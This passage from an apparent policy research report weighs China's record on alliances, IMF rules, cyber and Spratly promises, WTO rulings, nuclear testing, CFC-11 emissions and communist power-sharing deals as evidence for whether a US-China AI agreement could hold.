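War is a hard test of a government's promises, because keeping them may mean sending its own soldiers to fight. Researchers once thought that allies kept such promises only about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) examined what each treaty required and counted only the wars it covered. A state that promised help against Russia, for example, breaks no promise by staying out of its ally's war with Italy. Measured this way, alliances were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time.

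Later estimates are lower. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extends the data to 2003 and puts compliance at 50 per cent. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* puts it at about two-thirds over two hundred years. Compliance was lower after 1945, especially in alliances of many states, but a few closely related cases account for much of that decline. The estimates depend on how researchers define a breach, and none of them suggests that treaties are generally worthless.

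In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that states were more likely to break an alliance if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break one, which she attributed to the milder consequences they face for doing so. China is both a major power and a non-democracy, and its power has changed enormously.

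Nieman and Gibler dispute the claim that democracy makes states more reliable allies. They argue that dangerous surroundings tend to produce authoritarian governments, because a country under threat builds up its army and concentrates power. The same dangers also make alliances harder to honour. When they take account of this, they find that democracies are no more reliable than other states.

Alliances are an imperfect guide to an AI agreement because allies usually share an enemy, while the United States and China would be promising to restrain themselves for each other's benefit.

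### Monetary promises and the rule of law

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept a permanent duty, under Article VIII of its founding treaty, not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. A government that accepts this duty must, for example, let companies obtain foreign currency to pay foreign suppliers. Governments are tempted to break this rule when foreign currency runs short, and the IMF rarely punishes those that do.

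Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 members of the International Monetary Fund between 1967 and 1997. Among governments that had accepted the duty not to restrict current-account payments, she found that compliance from 1982 to 1995 depended heavily on the rule of law and hardly at all on democracy, after allowing for economic pressures. She measured the rule of law on a six-point scale that a risk-analysis firm compiled for investors. A country near the top of the scale was 45 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than a similar country well below the middle.

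The records of individual countries don't fit a simple ranking of regimes. Saudi Arabia and Qatar never broke the rule after accepting it, while Britain restricted payments from 1967 to 1971 and Italy from 1975 to 1982. Simmons lists China, along with India and Poland, among the countries that had restrictions in place soon after accepting the rule. This is weak evidence that China broke its commitment, because it had been committed for three years at most and Simmons did not check whether the IMF had temporarily approved the restrictions.

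Simmons's finding about the rule of law is more troubling for anyone who hopes to hold China to an agreement, because China's courts answer to the party. She argues that a law-abiding government has more reputation to lose by breaking a promise, since investors expect it to keep its word. That explanation may not apply to an AI limit, which investors would have little reason to enforce. Beijing would worry about Washington's reaction, which could be severe whatever investors thought of Chinese courts.

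### The selection problem

High compliance can make a treaty look more effective than it is, because governments tend to sign treaties they already mean to keep. Suppose 50 of 100 governments have no wish to do what a treaty forbids. Forty of them sign, along with five of the governments that do want to do it. Even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, 40 of the 45 signatories (89 per cent) will comply, while only 10 of the 55 other governments (18 per cent) will behave as the treaty requires, so the treaty will appear to have worked very well.

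Simmons found that accepting Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions from 87 to 69 per cent for otherwise similar countries. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed her data and concluded that the commitment itself had little effect. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signing, and from then on they behaved much like countries that had already signed.

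Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If only sick people take it, comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the drug from that of the illness. She therefore used a statistical model that tries to allow for causes nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Such models depend on assumptions about those causes. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year, matching signatories to similar non-signatories, and still found an effect.

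Von Stein argues that the treaty mainly screens out governments that would break it. She notes that the IMF urges members to accept the duty only after they have removed most of their restrictions. Governments might instead behave well before signing to earn a good reputation, but she thinks this unlikely, because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, and a government that cared so much about its reputation would be unlikely to sacrifice it so soon.

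Screening can still be useful. If Beijing kept to a verifiable limit on AI for two years, its signature on a later agreement would be better evidence that it would comply than a signature given at the start of negotiations. But screening does not protect against a government that later changes its mind, and AI could give either government a strong reason to do so.

Some governments also sign treaties they plan to break. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2011) argues that autocrats may promise not to torture and then do it anyway to show the opposition how far they will go to stay in power. This motive hardly applies to an AI limit, because breaking one would threaten a nuclear-armed rival, while torture mostly harms a regime's own citizens.

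The evidence on treaties is fairly discouraging, whoever signs them. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently worked. For the rest, including security treaties, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help.

### Which autocracies cooperate

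Averages for all autocracies mix one-party states with military juntas and personal dictatorships. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez separated them in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), using records of dealings between states from 1990 to 2004. They expected a government to cooperate more if others at home could hold its leader to account, if the leader could not easily reverse policy, and if outsiders could see how the government made decisions. One-party states cooperated more than personal dictatorships, as expected. However, the study counts many friendly acts that involve no lasting promise as cooperation, so its results are only indirect evidence about keeping treaties.

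Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, found little or no difference in compliance between democracies and most kinds of autocracy. The exception was "bossism", in which one man dominates a ruling party. Bosses signed more agreements than democracies did and kept fewer of them. Other governments were also less likely to comply when their partner was a boss, so distrust seems to have reduced compliance on both sides.

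China used to fit the more reassuring category. Deng Xiaoping's successors shared power with other senior officials and handed it over after a fixed time, but Xi has moved the country towards one-man rule. If Chyzh is right, the agreements China kept in the 1990s are a less reliable guide to its conduct today. But few such rulers have led countries as powerful as China, so her average for them may not fit Xi well either.

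### Two promises on one day

On 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping made two promises at the White House with Barack Obama. He and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. Xi also said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it was turning reefs into artificial islands.

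China seems to have partly kept the first promise for a time. In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the good behaviour came before the promise, as it did with the IMF's members. The American Justice Department's hacking charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014 might have contributed, as might China's reorganisation of its armed forces. The United States was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit, and Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to head them off.

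The theft later resumed, or became visible again. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from companies around the world. China denied the accusation. The two countries had begun a trade war by then, so Beijing had less goodwill to lose, but some of the alleged hacking predated the trade war.

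Investigators took months or years to connect a break-in with a particular group, and even that did not prove that China had broken the agreement, which allowed ordinary espionage. Chinese hackers who took the plans for an aircraft engine violated it only if they meant to help Chinese companies compete, and China could always say that they had another purpose.

Other countries could see that China had broken its Spratly promise. By the end of 2016, commercial satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on China's artificial islands and fighter hangars on the three largest. American officials reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles there in 2018. The United States withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise that year, but China kept the weapons there.

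Chinese officials answer that the weapons are defensive and that American naval patrols have militarised the area. Xi was also stating an intention, with no treaty behind it, and he did not define "militarization". A lawyer might therefore hesitate to call the weapons a breach, but any American president who relied on Xi's statement would have been badly misled.

The two promises are worth comparing because the same leader made them to the same president on the same day. China complied better on cyber theft, even though other governments could see a breach much more easily in the Spratlys. The Americans had threatened sanctions over the hacking but no comparable penalty over the islands. China also values control of the South China Sea more than any particular set of stolen designs.

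### Trade rules

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it promised to cut tariffs, open protected industries to foreign companies and accept rulings on its trade policies. It revised more than 2,000 laws and regulations and exposed many state-owned companies to foreign competition. In return, it gained much more secure access to foreign markets.

Exporters usually notice a new tariff or quota at once, because they lose sales. China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, led to a typical dispute. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012 and won in 2014. China complied the following year by abolishing its export quotas and taxes on these metals, but it had already benefited from them for several years, and WTO rulings do not require compensation for past harm.

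A country can also comply formally while changing little in practice. In 2012, the WTO ruled against China's restrictions on foreign card-payment processors, but none received a licence to clear payments in Chinese currency until American Express did in 2020. Hidden subsidies are harder to detect than tariffs. China did not report the subsidies paid by its provinces and cities until 2016, fifteen years after joining the WTO.

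American officials conclude that China follows the letter of its obligations but evades their purpose. This complaint is reasonable about subsidies, but American compliance with WTO rulings is hardly better. In 2019 and 2022, China won permission to retaliate against the United States for failing to carry out a ruling, and up to 2024 no country had won such permission against China. The United States also disabled the WTO's appeals court in 2019 by blocking the appointment of new judges.

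### Nuclear tests and exports

China carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced that it would stop. Two months later, it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. When it stopped, China had tested 45 times and the United States more than 1,000 times, so a permanent stop left China with much less test data than its main rival.

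In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that China made a real military sacrifice by signing the nuclear test ban treaty and got no material reward that would explain it. He thinks Chinese leaders did not want other countries to see them as the obstacle to a popular treaty. If he is right, the moratorium is strong evidence against the view that party-states never give up anything valuable for an agreement. A sceptic can answer that China hurried through a last series of tests during the negotiations and signed when it had learned most of what it needed. Even so, Chinese weapons designers would surely have found uses for more tests over the next thirty years.

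In February 2026, the US State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network reliably detects explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. The accusation is unproven, but it shows that countries can still dispute small violations of a limit that is generally well monitored.

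China has a mixed record of keeping its promises not to help other countries build nuclear weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. American intelligence discovered the sale, and the United States threatened sanctions. It did not impose them after China promised, in May 1996, not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors.

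A year later, China told Washington that it would begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it largely kept that promise. American companies could then sell nuclear technology to China. China was less willing to give up its nuclear work in Pakistan. After joining the main group of nuclear suppliers in 2004, it agreed to build more power reactors there, which the United States considered a breach of the group's rules. China said an earlier contract covered them. China had more to lose by holding back in Pakistan, which is a close partner and a rival of India.

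### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that destroy it, including CFC-11, a gas used in making insulating foam. China joined in 1991 and promised to end CFC production by 2010. In 1999 an international fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China announced that it had stopped almost all production in 2007.

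CFC-11 breaks down slowly, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have kept falling at a predictable rate. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the American government's atmospheric research agency reported from global measurements that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Their data suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia but could not identify a country.

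Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues narrowed down where the CFC-11 was coming from in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used frequent readings from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Clean air from the Pacific gave them a background level, and the readings jumped above it when the wind had crossed a source of CFC-11. They used weather models to trace where each batch of air had been, then worked backwards to the pattern of emissions that best explained all the jumps together.

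Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take about 3,000 tonnes, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, but they thought leaks were unlikely to explain such a rise and that someone was probably making the gas again. They could not say where the rest of the global rise came from, because many parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

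In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam, probably because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered or approved this. The simplest explanation is that small factories broke Chinese law and local officials missed it or ignored it.

The Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand companies, destroyed illegal stocks, prosecuted offenders and began building their own monitoring network. Park, Rigby and colleagues reported in 2021 that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, returning by 2019 to their level before the rise. Measurements of related chemicals suggested that production had started to fall in 2017 or 2018. Part of the decline may therefore have come before the first public report, perhaps because China was already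 closing polluting factories for other reasons.

This is the best-documented case of a Chinese violation that ended after outsiders found it. It also complicates the argument that a party-state controls its companies well enough to cheat in secret. Here the state apparently failed to control them, and although it wanted to comply, it needed foreign measurements to learn how large the problem was. But Beijing gave up very little by stopping the factories, and it would have had far more reason to resist if the gas had given its army an advantage.

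### Detection, cost or subject matter

In *China in a World of Orders* (2019), Johnston offers one explanation for China's uneven conduct. He argues that there is no single international order for China to support or reject, but at least eight, each with its own rules on a subject such as trade, military affairs, the environment or political development. China strongly supports the rules that protect state sovereignty and accepts much of the trading system, but it rejects rules that favour liberal democracy at home. Hong Kong fits this pattern because the treaty Britain accuses China of breaking concerns how China governs its own territory.

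An agreement's subject matter is a good first guide to whether China will keep it, but it doesn't explain why Chinese hacking for commercial gain fell and then rose again, or why China gave up nuclear tests while fortifying reefs. The table compares the cases by how easily others could detect a breach and what China risked by committing one.

| Promise | Could others detect a breach? | What China risked | Result |
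|---|---|---|---|
| No theft of trade secrets | Partly, after long investigations | American sanctions | Less theft for a time, then a return |
| No militarisation of the Spratlys | Yes, from satellites | Little beyond criticism | Weapons on the islands |
| Obey WTO rulings | Usually, except for hidden subsidies | Legal retaliation and lost trade | Mostly compliance, often late |
| Stop nuclear tests | Yes, except for small explosions | Renewed testing by rivals and lasting damage to its image | No confirmed breach |
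| Stop making CFC-11 | Yes, but only after several years | Embarrassment and pressure from other members | Factories cheated, then emissions fell |

The balance between what China could gain from a breach and the penalty it faced explains the cases best. China has complied when a breach would bring it little or when other governments could penalize it. It has been least reliable when the gain was strategic and the penalty small, as in the Spratlys and Pakistan. Detection matters when someone is ready to act on it, but it explains little by itself, because the most visible breach was also the one China never reversed.

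This fits the weak version of the instrumental claim, in which Beijing accepts real restraint while it benefits from the agreement. The strong version is hard to square with the nuclear moratorium and the painful reforms China made to join the WTO. China partly wanted those reforms anyway, since reformers in Beijing used the WTO to overcome opposition at home. It is harder to argue that China also wanted to go three decades without a confirmed nuclear test.

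Democracies have also broken alliances and monetary promises, and the United States has ignored WTO rulings and withdrawn from treaties it no longer wanted, so the record gives much less support to the idea that only party-states break agreements. The cases do suggest a difference in secrecy that matters for AI. The cyber theft and the sale of ring magnets were secret, and in both cases China denied wrongdoing or admitted nothing until others had evidence.

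None of these promises covered anything that might give one country a decisive advantage over the other. Nuclear testing comes closest, but a few secret tests in the 2000s would not have let China disarm the United States. If a secret AI project could do that, the gain from cheating would be far larger than in any of the cases above, and threats that reduced hacking for a few years might not prevent cheating on AI.

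## Coalitions and autonomy deals with communist parties

The stakes of sharing a government with a communist party are closer to those people fear with AI, because either partner could destroy the other if it gained full control of the state. For each of the main attempts, the table lists who controlled the army and police, who outside the deal could enforce it, and how it ended.

| Arrangement | Army and police | Outside enforcement | How it ended |
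|---|---|---|---|
| First united front, China, 1923–27 | The Nationalists' army | None | The Nationalists purged the Communists |
| Second united front, China, 1937–45 | Each party had its own army | None | Armed clashes, then new talks |
| Coalition plan, China, 1946 | Each party had its own army | An American mediator who promised no troops | Civil war |
| Poland and Hungary, 1945–47 | Communists ran the police, with Soviet troops present | The Soviet Union, on the Communists' side | One-party rule |
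| Czechoslovakia, 1945–48 | Communists ran the police, and the army stood aside | None | One-party rule |
| Tibet, 1951–59 | The Chinese army | None | A revolt and the end of Tibetan self-government |
| Hong Kong, 1997–2020 | A Chinese garrison, and police under a government Beijing appointed | None, though Britain could protest | Beijing imposed a security law |
| Poland, 1989 | The Communist government | None | The Communists lost power peacefully |

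### The united fronts in China

In the early 1920s, China's Nationalist party, the Kuomintang, wanted to reunite the country by force and needed arms and money. The Soviet Union supplied both, and as part of the deal, members of the small Chinese Communist Party joined the Nationalists as individuals. They won seats on the Nationalists' central committee and organised workers and peasants. Soviet advisers helped set up a military academy, but Chiang Kai-shek ran it and went on to command the Nationalist army.

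The Nationalists and the Communists each expected to discard the other. On 5 April 1927, according to a listener's notes, Stalin told officials in Moscow that the Communists should squeeze the Nationalist right like a lemon and throw it away. A week later, Chiang's troops and allied gangsters attacked the Communist-led unions in Shanghai, which had seized much of the city just before his army arrived. They killed hundreds of people, and the purge soon spread. The Communist Party had nearly 58,000 members that April and perhaps 10,000 by the end of the year. Stalin had stated the instrumental claim plainly, but the Nationalists struck first, and they could because they had the army.

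The surviving Communists built their own army. When the two parties allied again in 1937, this time against Japan, Communist troops formally joined the national army but kept their own officers and territory. In January 1941, Nationalist forces surrounded a Communist column of about 9,000 in Anhui province and killed or captured most of it. The party survived easily because it had far more troops elsewhere. The separate armies caused quarrels within the second alliance, but they also prevented a repeat of 1927.

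### The Marshall mission

President Harry Truman sent George Marshall, the retired head of the American army, to China in December 1945 to help prevent a civil war. The Nationalists and Communists had already agreed to resume talks. *A shattered peace* (Cheng, 2023) cites a report in which Zhou Enlai, the Communists' chief negotiator, admitted that even sympathisers found the party's military campaigns hard to justify. Both sides needed a truce, and they announced one on 10 January 1946. Three weeks later, China's main parties agreed at a conference on a plan for a coalition government.

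The coalition government's highest body would be a State Council of 40 members. The Nationalists would fill 20 seats, and the conference left the division of the other 20 for later. Important changes of policy would need two-thirds of the votes, so 14 members could block them if everyone attended. The Nationalists later accepted a formula that gave the Communists eight seats, their ally the Democratic League four, the anti-Communist Youth Party four and independents four. That left the Communists and the League two votes short of a veto. The Communists demanded ten seats for themselves, which with the League's four would have given the two parties the 14 votes they needed.

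Cheng thinks even 14 votes would have been a largely symbolic veto, because a simple majority would decide whether a bill counted as an important change. The Nationalists needed only one vote from another party for that majority. They also told Marshall that they would let 12 votes block a vital decision, and that the Communists had refused this too. By then relations were so bad that no formula was likely to satisfy both parties.

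On 25 February, with Marshall as adviser, the two parties also agreed to merge their armies. The text, which survives in the State Department's *Basis for Military Reorganization and for the Integration of the Communist Forces*, set these numbers of divisions, each of no more than 14,000 men:

| | Nationalist | Communist |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country after 12 months | 90 | 18 |
| Whole country after 18 months | 50 | 10 |
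| North China after 18 months | 11 | 7 |

Chiang would command the whole army, but if he removed a Communist officer during the merger, the senior Communist in the government would nominate the replacement. Chiang could use the army against unrest at home only with the State Council's approval, so the argument over council seats was partly about control of the troops. Neither party could keep a secret or independent force.

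These terms were good for the Communists. Their ten divisions would stay separate from Nationalist ones even at the end, and in North China, where most of their troops were, the Nationalists would outnumber them by less than two to one. Cheng concludes that even if both sides had carried out the agreement in full, the party could still have gone back to war.

Enforcement was much weaker. A headquarters in Beiping, as Beijing was then called, supervised the truce and was also to carry out the army agreement. Its three commissioners, one Nationalist, one Communist and one American, had to agree before it could act, and the same rule applied to the teams it sent to trouble spots. Communist members used their veto to delay the teams, and at Chifeng, a town north of Beiping, one of them stopped turning up after agreeing to a concession that his superiors disliked. The truce allowed the Nationalists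 to move troops into Manchuria but required them to report the movements, which they did not do.

Marshall had few ways to pressure either side. He could warn Chiang that American aid might shrink if he refused to compromise, but Chiang had an intelligence report that Washington would back him regardless. The United States had also agreed during the war to train and equip 39 divisions for Chiang's government, according to a statement by Truman (Truman Library, 1946), so the Communists could hardly regard Marshall as neutral. He never promised to protect either party if the other attacked.

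Both sides cheated from the start. Communist troops were attacking the port of Yingkou when the truce took effect and continued for another day or so. Eyewitnesses said the Nationalists broke the truce more habitually. Before signing the army agreement, Communist leaders decided to relabel half their regular troops as local militia and hide the locations of a third of their military officials. They then missed the deadlines for listing their units, while the Nationalists submitted their lists in March and April.

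In March, the Nationalists' central committee ratified the coalition plan but proposed changes that would have weakened the checks on the president. On 18 March, the Communist leadership told Zhou to withdraw all his recent concessions. According to Alexander's *The Chinese Defeat Marshall*, Chiang agreed in April to postpone the National Assembly, which was to adopt a constitution, then in July called it for November on his own authority. By then a full civil war was under way, and the Communists won it in 1949.

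In *American Views on the Situation In China, 1947*, Marshall (1947) blamed both Nationalist reactionaries, who he thought had never meant to carry out the coalition plan, and Communists who would not compromise. He added that the Communists had not seemed irreconcilable the previous February. China Daily's *The Kuomintang breaks an armistice and an agreement* (2021), which gives the official Chinese version, blames only the Nationalists.

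The hidden troops are good evidence that the Communist Party never intended to rely on the agreement, but any party with its history would probably have hidden some. Chiang had ordered the 1927 purge of the Communists, and ChinaFile's *Mission Impossible* notes that he would pursue a political solution only if they were prepared to give up their armies.

### Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia

At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin promised Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill that Poland would have a broader government and then free elections. Soviet troops already occupied the country. Stanisław Mikołajczyk, a former prime minister of the Polish government in exile, joined the new coalition in June as a deputy prime minister, but the Communists kept the Ministry of Public Security. Its officers arrested candidates and activists of his Peasant Party. In the January 1947 election, officials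 falsified the count and gave the party about 10 per cent of the vote. Mikołajczyk fled in October, expecting to be arrested.

| Country | Communist vote in a largely free election | Official result once Communists controlled the state |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | No such election | 80 per cent for the Communist-led bloc, 1947 |
| Hungary | 17 per cent, 1945 | Over 95 per cent for a single list, 1949 |
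| Czechoslovakia | 38 per cent, 1946 | About 89 per cent for a single list, 1948 |

Hungary held a free election in November 1945, and the Smallholders' Party won 57 per cent of the vote. The Soviet commander insisted on a coalition in which a Communist ran the Interior Ministry. This gave the Communists control of the political police, which accused leading Smallholders of conspiracy. Soviet forces arrested the Smallholders' general secretary in February 1947, and the prime minister resigned in May while abroad. Mátyás Rákosi, the Communist leader, later compared the method to cutting a salami slice by slice.

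The Soviet army decided the outcome in both countries, so these cases are better evidence of how Stalin behaved as an occupier than of how a communist party behaves in an equal partnership. Britain and the United States had Stalin's promise about Poland but no troops there to enforce it.

Czechoslovakia is a better test, because Soviet and American troops had left by the end of 1945. The Communists won the 1946 election fairly, with 38 per cent, and headed a coalition in which they also held the Interior Ministry. In February 1948 the interior minister replaced eight non-Communist police commanders in Prague with Communists and ignored a cabinet order to reverse the change. Twelve ministers from other parties resigned in protest, hoping to bring down the government. The Communists armed factory militias, occupied ministries and brought crowds onto the streets, while the defence minister,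 who sympathised with them, kept the army in its barracks. President Edvard Beneš feared civil war and Soviet intervention, and on 25 February he accepted a government the Communists had chosen.

Communists also sat in coalitions in western Europe after the war, without taking over. In France and Italy they never ran the Interior Ministry, and when the prime ministers dropped them in May 1947 they went into opposition. In Finland a Communist, Yrjö Leino, did run the Interior Ministry from 1945, but parliament censured him in May 1948, the president dismissed him, and his party lost seats in the election that July. The Communists did not control Finland's army, and the Soviet Union did not step in to save them. A party that controlled the police was evidently a danger to its coalition only when nobody stronger was willing to stop it.

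### Tibet's Seventeen-Point Agreement

In October 1950 the Chinese army defeated Tibet's small forces at Chamdo, in the east of the country. The following May, Tibetan delegates in Beijing signed a seventeen-point agreement. Tibet would become part of the People's Republic, let the Chinese army in and eventually merge its own troops into it. In return, Beijing would leave the Dalai Lama's position and Tibet's political system as they were, protect the monasteries and not impose reforms. The delegates later said they had signed under threat of further invasion. No foreign government guaranteed the terms.

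Beijing showed some restraint at first. The Dalai Lama's government continued to function, and in April 1952 Mao told officials to postpone merging the armies because the party lacked both supplies and popular support in Tibet. Chinese troops there were short of food until the first two highways opened in December 1954. This early restraint fits the weak version of the instrumental claim, but that version doesn't fully explain why Mao again put off reform in central Tibet in 1957, for at least six years, when the roads were already open.

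The agreement did not cover the Tibetan areas of neighbouring Chinese provinces. Beijing began taking land from landlords and monasteries there in the mid-1950s, which set off revolts, and thousands of refugees and fighters moved to Lhasa. An uprising began in the city on 10 March 1959. The Dalai Lama fled a week later, and on 28 March Beijing dissolved his government. He then repudiated the agreement and accused China of breaking it. Beijing says the Tibetan leadership broke it by rebelling. By 1959, only Beijing had an army that could settle the dispute by force.

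### Hong Kong from 1984 to the security law

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in December 1984. China would take over the British colony in 1997 but leave it a high degree of autonomy in everything except defence and foreign affairs. Hong Kong would keep its own courts, police, freedoms and capitalist economy for 50 years. The Declaration is a registered treaty, but it gave no court or arbitrator power to rule on disputes. A joint body where the two governments discussed disputes closed at the start of 2000. China's parliament could also issue binding interpretations of Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law.

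Much of the bargain held for years. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a local security bill, and the Hong Kong government withdrew it. Courts stayed independent, and newspapers criticised Beijing. The clearest change came in August 2014, when Beijing ruled that voters could elect the city's leader directly, but only from candidates approved by a committee loyal to Beijing.

On 30 June 2017, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said that the Joint Declaration was a historical document with no practical significance and did not bind the central government in running Hong Kong. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing enacted a national security law for the city, which took effect on 30 June 2020 without a vote in the local legislature. The law set up a mainland security office outside the jurisdiction of Hong Kong's courts and allowed mainland courts to try some cases. In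 2021, Beijing cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. Britain then declared that China was in continuing breach of the Declaration.

Chinese officials now defend their position more carefully than Lu did. They argue that the treaty was mainly about returning the territory, which is complete, and that the promises of autonomy were China's own statement of policy and gave Britain no right to supervise. They add that every state may protect its security and that the law restored order after violent protests. The unrest was real, but the legal argument is hard to reconcile with the Declaration's seventh paragraph, in which both governments agree to implement the paragraphs before it, including the promises of autonomy.

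China had less to lose by 2020, because Hong Kong's economy had fallen relative to China's, from about 18 per cent of its size in 1997 to under 3 per cent. The United States ended the city's special trading status and sanctioned officials, and Britain offered many residents a route to citizenship, but neither country could make China change course. Beijing observed much of the agreement for well over a decade, although nobody could force it to, and then stopped observing important parts when it thought its control was at risk.

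### The Polish Round Table

Poland's communist party shared power in 1989 and lost it. The government had banned the independent trade union Solidarity in 1982, but after strikes and years of economic failure it wanted Solidarity to take some responsibility for painful reforms. The two sides negotiated from 6 February to 5 April.

The two sides agreed to legalise Solidarity and hold an election that the Communists thought they couldn't lose. The party and its allies would get 299 of the 460 seats in the lower house, the Sejm, and everyone could compete for the other 161. Voters would freely elect a new Senate of 100 members. The two chambers would then choose a president with strong powers. Both sides expected this to be the Communist leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski.

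Solidarity won all 161 open seats in the Sejm and 99 in the Senate. Voters also rejected 33 of the 35 senior figures who were standing unopposed on the government's national list, and the rules provided no way to fill those seats. Solidarity could have taken advantage of this, but it let the government change the rules so that the communist party and its allies still got the 299 seats reserved for them. In July several Solidarity members spoiled their ballots or stayed away, and Jaruzelski became president with one vote more than he needed.

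Two small parties that had followed the Communists for four decades then sided with Solidarity. Their 103 seats and Solidarity's 161 made 264, well over half of the Sejm. In August the Sejm elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, as prime minister. The Communists kept the interior and defence ministries until the following July but did not use them to overturn the result. Soviet troops were still in Poland, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not order them to intervene.

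A communist party that controls the army and police can still give way, as Poland's did. It would otherwise have had to fight most of the country, probably without Soviet help. The example is discouraging for leaders in Beijing. The first round of voting in Poland took place on 4 June 1989, the day the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and the Polish party dissolved itself within eight months.

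### Research on when shared power lasts

Political scientists have compared many more settlements, mostly after civil wars and mostly without communists. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) covers 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, of which 20 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Walter's *Designing Transitions from Civil War* reports that the warring parties held formal peace talks in 17 of the 41 and carried out a settlement in eight. Talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise.

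Walter argues that rivals often agree on how to divide power but then fail to get through disarmament. The side that disarms first can no longer punish cheating or defend itself, so even a plan that is 95 per cent safe may look too dangerous. Disarming gradually only postpones the problem. The Chinese agreement of 1946 tried to avoid it by letting the Communists keep ten divisions, but they still thought it safer to hide troops.

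Outside guarantees may be less effective than their perfect record suggests, since foreign powers might prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to work. Marshall's failure still fits her theory, because he offered mediation and training but no protection.

*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. It found that peace was more likely to last when the settlement shared or divided more kinds of power, out of political, military, territorial and economic. China's 1946 agreements dealt with political and military power but collapsed within months, so written terms are not enough. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examined 16 agreements with military provisions from 1980 to 1996, and found that peace had better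 prospects where the parties carried out those provisions completely.

Between 1989 and 2004, 70 of 83 peace agreements provided for some kind of power-sharing. *From Words to Deeds* (Jarstad and Nilsson 2008) examined whether the parties carried out such provisions. Peace was more likely to last where they carried out the military and territorial ones, while carrying out the political ones made no difference. The paper argues that letting a rival's troops into the army is expensive and risky, so it shows that a government is serious, whereas a government can hand out cabinet posts at little expense or risk. In eastern Europe, Communists gave other parties many cabinet posts while holding the interior ministry themselves.

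These results have the same selection problem that von Stein found with treaties, because rivals who already intend to keep the peace will find it easier to merge their armies. *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"* by Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) concludes, contrary to Hartzell and Hoddie, that rules such as proportional representation and regional autonomy do not stop conflict from returning.

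Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, review research on dictators who share power with rivals at home. They say that a deal shares power only if breaking it would hurt the ruler. Otherwise the ruler is just handing out money or jobs, as Saudi Arabia does when it gives citizens well-paid public posts in return for staying out of politics. By that standard, Hong Kong received wide freedoms but little power, because it could not punish Beijing for withdrawing them.

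Either institutions, such as a legislature with control over policy, or the threat of force can deter a ruler from breaking a power-sharing deal. Weak institutions do little to make the ruler's promise believable, because the ruler can ignore them. A rival then needs weapons or allies in the army to defend its share of power. But it could use them to overthrow the ruler, who may therefore refuse to share power at all. Meng and colleagues call this a double-edged sword. Chiang faced it in 1946, when the ten divisions that would have protected the Communists from him could also have helped them defeat him.

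### How far this applies to the United States and China

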